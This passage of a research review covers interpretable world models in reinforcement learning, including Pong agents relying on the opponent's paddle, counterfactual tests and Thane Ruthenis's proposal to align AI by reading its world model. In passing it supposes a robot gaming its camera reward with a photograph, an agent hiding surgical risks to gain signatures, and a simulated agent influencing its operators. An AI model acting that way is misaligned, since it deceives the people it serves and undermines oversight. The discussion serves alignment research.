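When Delfosse and colleagues read the decision tree for Pong, they found that it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the position of that paddle. They found a 99.6% correlation between the two positions over 100,000 frames of random play.

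They tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots and the ordinary pixel-based agents both fell to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network, had not revealed the problem. For the pixel-based agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a person would have assumed that these agents were following the ball. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not what the agents used it for.

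The researchers corrected the shortcut by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the SCoBots. The new agents could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. In the ordinary game they averaged 17.5 out of a maximum of 21, compared with 17.2 before the correction and 16.4 for the pixel-based agent. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so no one could have detected the shortcut or its removal from the ordinary score.

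Removing an object works only if the agent doesn't need it. A good Pong player might watch the opponent to decide where to aim, which the corrected agents couldn't do. Delfosse and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball, and found that it no longer relied on the opponent.

### Altering games to expose shortcuts

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to many more games. Its tool, HackAtari, changes values in the game's memory while an agent plays. Most of these changes should make the game easier for a person, or at least no harder. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The table shows how six pixel-based agents performed without further training.

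| | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers asked more than 120 people to play 15 games and one altered version of each. Each person played one game. People scored higher on 13 of the altered versions. Their scores fell slightly on one and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents overall, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games.

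A lower score doesn't identify the shortcut, though. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, which is trivial when all the cars have stopped. Yet with the cars stopped, four agents that normally scored between 27 and 34 scored at or near 0. They might have used the cars' movement to time their steps, or the stationary cars might have been so unfamiliar that the networks' outputs no longer made sense. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in Pong because the decision tree suggested a specific explanation, which could then be tested in the altered game.

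Object-centric agents also failed many of these tests, so an agent can have every object's position and still rely on the wrong object. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents, and SCoBots lost less than 30% of their score on nine games, but most changes to the rules caused large drops in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports the same pattern for agents that see objects with the background masked out.

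### Changing one object in the model

A world model lets researchers run similar tests without altering the real environment. These tests produce counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for the agent to act differently. Such explanations don't always need a world model. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Olson and colleagues studied how minimal changes to an Atari image could alter an agent's action. But a world model can also predict what would happen after the change.

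*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes three steps: infer the situation behind the observations, change one thing, and roll the model forward with everything else the same. For instance, if a person changes how a robot grasps an object, the object's weight should stay the same.

In the block world, suppose red is at (1, 2) and has to reach (3, 2). Blue is in the way at (2, 2), and green is directly below blue at (2, 1), as it was throughout training. Three agents start by moving red up. The first agent moves red up if blue is in the cell to the right of red, and otherwise moves it right. The second moves red up if green is in the next column, and otherwise moves it right. The third always starts by moving red up. The table shows what a correct world model predicts if red moves right, and what each agent does.

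| Change | If red moves right | Agent using blue | Agent using green | Agent that starts with up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Red stays | Up | Up | Up |
| Blue to (4, 4) | Red moves | Right | Up | Up |
| Green to (4, 1) | Red stays | Up | Right | Up |
| Yellow moved elsewhere | Red stays | Up | Up | Up |

In the original scene, the explanation from the world model is that each agent goes up because blue is in the way. This is true only of the first agent. The second agent uses a shortcut, relying on green as the agent in Pong relies on the opponent's paddle.

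When the model is rolled forward without blue, the first agent reaches the goal in two moves, while the others need at least four because they go up first. Without green, the second agent keeps trying to move right into blue and never reaches the goal.

Changing one object at a time can still miss a dependency. An agent that goes up if either blue or green is in the next column would go up after each of these changes, just like the third agent. A person would have to move both blocks at the same time to tell the two agents apart.

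The change also has to affect the policy's input. If the agent plans by searching, the person has to rerun the search from the edited slots. If the policy takes the image directly as input, they have to change the image or the simulator instead.

### When the world model is wrong

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested the frozen world models of five agents separately from their policies and found that strong agents can have weak models. It found the same gap between quality of play and quality of model across a standard set of 26 Atari games. A rollout from a weak model may misrepresent what would have happened if the situation had been changed, so the safest check is to make the same change in the real game or simulator where possible.

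A readable world model can also learn the same false connection as an agent. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) use a tool called COMET, unrelated to the agent of that name, to extract formulas for a game from the game's memory. From about 8,000 steps of Pong, the tool correctly identified the ball's speed but matched the opponent's speed to the ball's vertical speed. The opponent actually moves up or down according to the ball's position, but the wrong formula was simpler and fitted the data in most cases. The researchers suggest changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the rule for the opponent's movement still holds.

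It is also hard to tell whether a different action would have worked better, because chance may have affected the result and a fair comparison needs the same luck for both actions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no amount of ordinary training data can settle the question in general. Suppose a block ends up somewhere between 0 and 1 after either a gentle or a hard push, with every position equally likely. If a gentle push moved it to 0.8, a hard one might also have moved it to 0.8, or to 0.2. Both possibilities fit the data because nobody observes both pushes with the same luck.

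The paper's solution is to assume that the hidden disturbance adds about the same amount whichever action the agent takes. The estimate is then

observed result + predicted result of the other action − predicted result of the actual action.

If the model predicts 10 cm for a gentle push and 14 cm for a hard one, and the gentle push moved the block 8 cm, the estimate for the hard push is 8 + 14 − 10 = 12 cm. On four simulated systems, this correction raised the share of variation in true outcomes that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The correction is less reliable if the disturbance scales the action. For example, if a worn motor delivers only 80% of each push, the hard push would move the block 11.2 cm, not 12 cm. The correction can also fail when objects suddenly come into contact, which is a serious limitation for explaining collisions.

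This uncertainty doesn't affect why an agent chose its action, since the result wasn't yet available to the policy. But it does matter for deciding whether a failure came from a bad choice or bad luck.

### Testing explanations on people

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested whether counterfactual images help people understand an agent. They extended DreamerV3 with a reverse world model, which predicts an earlier state from a later one. When a person names the action they expected, the system generates an image of what the world should have looked like for the agent to take that action.

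In an online experiment, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people chosen at random also saw the generated images. Participants then had to identify which of four objects had changed and which of four things had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

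Singh and colleagues report that the images significantly improved people's understanding of the agent. But they had deliberately trained the agent in a world where these objects never moved, so the images may have helped mainly by showing the original layout, which would let people find the cause by spotting the difference. The comparison group received no explanation, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the images work better than a simpler explanation.

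DreamerV3 is scene-centric, so the study doesn't test whether slots help people either. Participants in the HackAtari study played the games but didn't judge explanations, and in the SCoBots experiments the researchers themselves acted as the experts who corrected the agents. For a more direct test, researchers could show people an agent's slots, move one object and ask them to predict the agent's next action. They could then compare these predictions with those of people who saw only the video.

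## The safety case for readable world models

The agents in the previous sections play games and move blocks, and people read their world models mainly to find mistakes. Thane Ruthenis, who works on the theory of agents, has the much larger aim of aligning AI, which means getting it to pursue the goals people intend. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an essay online by February 2023, he argues that people could align even a very capable AI if they could fully read and edit its world model, and that they wouldn't have to understand its plans or values.

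Ruthenis starts from the premise that people care about things that sensors can't measure directly. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever its camera shows the red block in the corner. It could get the reward by holding a photograph of that scene in front of the lens. If its designers could find the block's position in the robot's world model, they could reward that instead, provided the model represents a block differently from a photograph of one. Ruthenis hopes to do the same with far more abstract targets.

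His argument has three premises: a capable agent will keep its knowledge in one module with a consistent format, the concepts in that module will resemble ours, and reading it will be enough to align an agent.

### One module in one format

Ruthenis cites the Gooder Regulator Theorem to argue that agents need a world model. According to this theorem, if an agent acts optimally from a summary of its training data, the summary must keep everything in the data that affects the best action. For example, a self-driving car has to keep information about dark clouds, because rain affects driving, but it can ignore planes. The theorem doesn't determine the summary's format, so the running-total vector from the first section would satisfy it just as well as five neat slots would.

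Ruthenis argues for a single module because separate ones would stop being useful. An AI that plays chess and debates people on different days can keep a separate model for each activity. But if a chess opponent argues with the AI during a game, the argument may distract the opponent from the board, and losing may change the opponent's mood. Each model then needs information from the other. A planner may need any fact at any time, so Ruthenis expects all concepts to end up in a format the planner can use. Someone who worked out that format could then read the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time.

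C-SWM is a small example of this benefit, because a person can read all of its block slots in the same way. But its designers built in that common format, so the example doesn't show that an agent would develop one by itself.

Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from language models points the other way. He cites ROME, a method for editing facts in such models. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but it didn't mention the tower when the topic was Rome. Editing a fact about cheese didn't change what the model wrote about particular cheeses. He thinks that researchers have partly failed to find the unified model, and that partly it becomes useful only in more capable systems. Both explanations are possible, but with them no failure in a present-day model can count against the premise. (Newer language models may also behave differently.)

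He is less confident about the part of the module that simulates what might happen, because most of his arguments apply only to the agent's store of concepts. An overseer might therefore be able to read what an agent knows about people but not follow the future it is simulating.

### Concepts like ours

The second premise depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that useful concepts come mostly from the structure of the world rather than from the mind that learns them. If so, different learners in the same environment should arrive at similar concepts.

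*Natural Latents* (2025) proves a version of this for two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. It gives conditions under which one agent's variables must be a function of the other's, and the result is robust to small violations of those conditions. Roughly, separate parts of a system must each reveal the variable, and the variable must account for everything the parts have in common. For example, suppose the two halves of a block share only their colour. Either half reveals the colour, and someone who already knows the colour can learn nothing more about one half from the other.

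Consent fits these conditions less well. A signed form doesn't show whether a patient understood the risks of an operation, and a record of what the doctor explained doesn't show whether the patient agreed. Two agents might still share the concept, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

Researchers have also tested whether networks converge by comparing which items two networks place close together. If one network places a mug nearest to a cup and a bowl, and another places it nearest to a cup and a jug, the two lists overlap by half. But in a test with only five pictures, random lists of two neighbours would also overlap by half on average, so the scores need a correction for chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, applied such a correction and found that larger networks can score higher simply because of their size. After the correction,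 most of the apparent overall convergence disappeared. Items still had similar neighbours across networks, but the distances between them did not match. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same pattern with a different measure of distance.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Plato to Aristotle* that agreement between neighbours can't support the popular, much stronger claim that networks share a common representation. Agreement between neighbours is of little use to an overseer, who may know that a network represents a mug near a cup but still can't tell which numbers to edit. These comparisons also mostly involve image and text networks. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in models that predict the effects of actions as largely unexplored.

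### What each use would require

Ruthenis suggests four ways to use a readable world model.

| Use | What else it requires |
|---|---|
| Retrain the agent to pursue a concept found in the model | Training that the agent's existing goals don't lead astray |
| Keep only the world model and train a new policy on it | A model that works without the old agent and stays accurate wherever the new policy goes |
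| Write a search program that plans with the model | A better theory of how agents plan |
| Study the model directly, without a policy | A model that already contains the answers, since it can't learn more by itself |

The first three also need a target. Ruthenis suspects that "human values" may be too incoherent to serve as one. He has more hope for following instructions as the person meant them, or for corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction.

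A commenter objected that two agents with the same concepts can want very different things. Ruthenis agrees, noting that knowing what a paperclip is doesn't make anyone want more of them. He wants to use the concepts to set an agent's goals, and doesn't assume that good goals come with them. That answers the objection, but most of the difficulty is then in the steps after reading the world model. The first use also requires evidence that the policy acts on the concept, which reading the model can't provide.

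### Several rough copies of one concept

Another commenter on the essay argued that a model may contain several rough versions of a human concept and lack others, depending on its training. For example, it might have some versions of consent to an operation but not others. C-SWM similarly learned to represent only the two blocks that never moved.

| | Says yes | Signs | Doesn't object | Consents |
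|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient knows the risks, agrees and signs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patient knows the risks, agrees but doesn't sign | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doctor hides a serious risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patient is unconscious | No | No | Yes | No |

If nearly all the training cases are of the first kind, an overseer who finds any of the first three versions could easily mistake it for consent. An agent that tries to maximise signatures would then have a reason to hide risks. The commenter concludes that searching a finished model for good goals isn't enough, because the search has to influence how the model learns.

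Ruthenis accepts that an agent learns only the concepts it has a use for, and that "human values" may be a muddled concept. He expects his other targets to be more concrete. He says that if concepts shade into one another without natural boundaries, the natural abstraction hypothesis is false, and his essay assumes it is true. He makes this assumption clear but adds no evidence for it.

### Advising and manipulating

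A commenter on *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, Mayer's related proposal to design the algorithms that build a world model, raises a further objection. Nobody can write all of an agent's knowledge by hand, the commenter argues, but an algorithm that learns it from unlabelled data will produce an enormous collection of numbered, unnamed entities. Mayer replies that even this would be progress compared with current neural networks, and that general rules could make the structure clearer, much as avoiding arbitrary jumps makes code easier to follow.

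The commenter also doubts that low-level structure matters much for safety. Whether a model stores its knowledge in a graph or in some other form doesn't determine whether it advises people or manipulates them. An adviser and a manipulator may both correctly tell someone that a medicine is safe, but the manipulator might say so even if it weren't.

Mayer suggests finding the smallest set of concepts that a task needs and keeping the system from using any others, such as human psychology. The commenter answers that an algorithm that can learn about cars can also learn about people. Even an agent designing a better solar cell would work faster if it could persuade people to provide money and equipment. Someone would have to find the relevant concepts before removing them, which is the original problem.

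Ruthenis took no part in this exchange, but his essay suggests a reply. The format is only a means of reading the model, and the distinction between advice and manipulation would be among the concepts people could read with it. This might work for recognising manipulation by others, but whether the agent itself is manipulating someone depends partly on its own plan, which stays hidden in his scenario.

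### A world model without an agent

Between 22 and 26 September 2025, Ruthenis published five posts on a plan to build a world model without an agent. The first, *Research Agenda*, proposes a model in a symbolic language that people can read. The model would have to contain enough knowledge for people to reduce the danger from AI indirectly, for example by learning from it how to enhance human intelligence.

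Ruthenis proposes compression as the method. He expects the shortest exact description of a large data set to define each recurring pattern once and then refer back to it. To keep the description readable, he would measure its length in a language such as Python. Including a neural network would make the description much longer, since a million parameters of 16 bits each would add 16 million bits. The search for the description doesn't have to be symbolic, since he thinks earlier symbolic systems failed because they searched badly.

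He divides the work into three problems.

1. Learning an abstraction from a known set of variables. He considers the theory for this well developed.
2. Recognising a known abstraction when it turns up in different data. Slots face a simple version of this problem, since the red block covers different pixels in each image. He has a concept of the solution but hasn't formalised it.
3. Sorting raw data into sets in which the same structure recurs. This is circular, because sorting the data requires abstractions that the system can learn only from sorted data. In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3*, he writes that he hasn't done much work on it yet.

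Ruthenis expects significant parts of the plan to be wrong. He warns that a world model powerful enough to be useful could be dangerous even without an agent, and that the process that builds it might develop goals of its own. He says he might scale back the project if safety proves harder than he expects. His optimistic estimate is that the work will take three to five years.

Several commenters on the agenda thought it couldn't work as described. One argued that a learner without goals can't decide what to study, because there are endless facts to discover even about wrinkled shirts. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data. Another commenter cited a theorem by Shane Legg that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis answered that Wikipedia is complex too, but people can still find what they need in it.

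A third commenter worried that a model of the world has to include models of people, and that a simulated agent might try to influence whoever runs the simulation. Ruthenis counts this among the main dangers. His simplest remedy is to train only on data without agents, such as biology or physics. But a model that has never represented an agent would presumably have no concept of consent or deception, so he would lose the concepts he had hoped to find.

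The plan may also need more labour than is available. Computing power grows much faster than the number of researchers, so one critic expects developers to gain more from scaling up models they can't read than from designing readable ones. Ruthenis replies that general methods would do everything except the final reading, and that these methods improve with computing power. The critic doubts that anyone could automate those steps without first automating AI research itself. The plan might then be a good project for automated researchers, but that doesn't make it practical for people now.

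### From blocks to consent

The table sets the experiments against Ruthenis's premises.

| Premise | Support | Counter-evidence | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One module in one format | None from slot models, whose designers build the format in | ROME's edits carried over only partly | Whether more capable agents develop such a module |
| Concepts like ours | Networks with and without slots separate simple objects, and different networks agree on neighbours | Most overall similarity between networks disappears after correction | Abstract concepts in action-conditioned world models |
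| Reading is enough | In Pong, removing an object from an agent's readable inputs corrected a shortcut | A robot controller hardly used information that a probe could read | All four uses in a capable agent |

The object-centric results concern blocks, robot arms and simple games, and the methods behind them rely on features that only physical objects have. A mask of the red block's outline shows which slot describes it, and a simulator can move the block to check whether an edit to that slot had the right effect. These checks don't work for a concept like consent, because it has no outline in an image and nobody has a simulator that could show what should happen when an overseer removes it from a scene.

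Deception may not be visible. Two videos of people selling cars could be identical, with both sellers saying that the brakes work, although only one believes it. Training teaches a world model to represent this difference only if it affects something the model has to predict, such as one seller later refusing to drive the car. A model trained on short clips may never learn to represent deception.

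One commenter on Ruthenis's essay takes it for granted that objects such as chairs can be found in a world model, and sees many methods that should work once the data are good enough. They are very pessimistic about finding human values. The best method they know is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do, and they think it leaves far too many possibilities open. For example, a patient who signs a form may want the operation, or may only want to please the doctor.

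Another commenter is more hopeful, because even small language networks contain an easily found signal for whether a text is happy or sad. They treat this signal as a direct measure of how well a situation fits human values. The signal does show that even a concept without a physical outline can be read from a network. But a patient whose doctor hid the risks may be happy, and the signal wouldn't reveal that the patient never gave informed consent.
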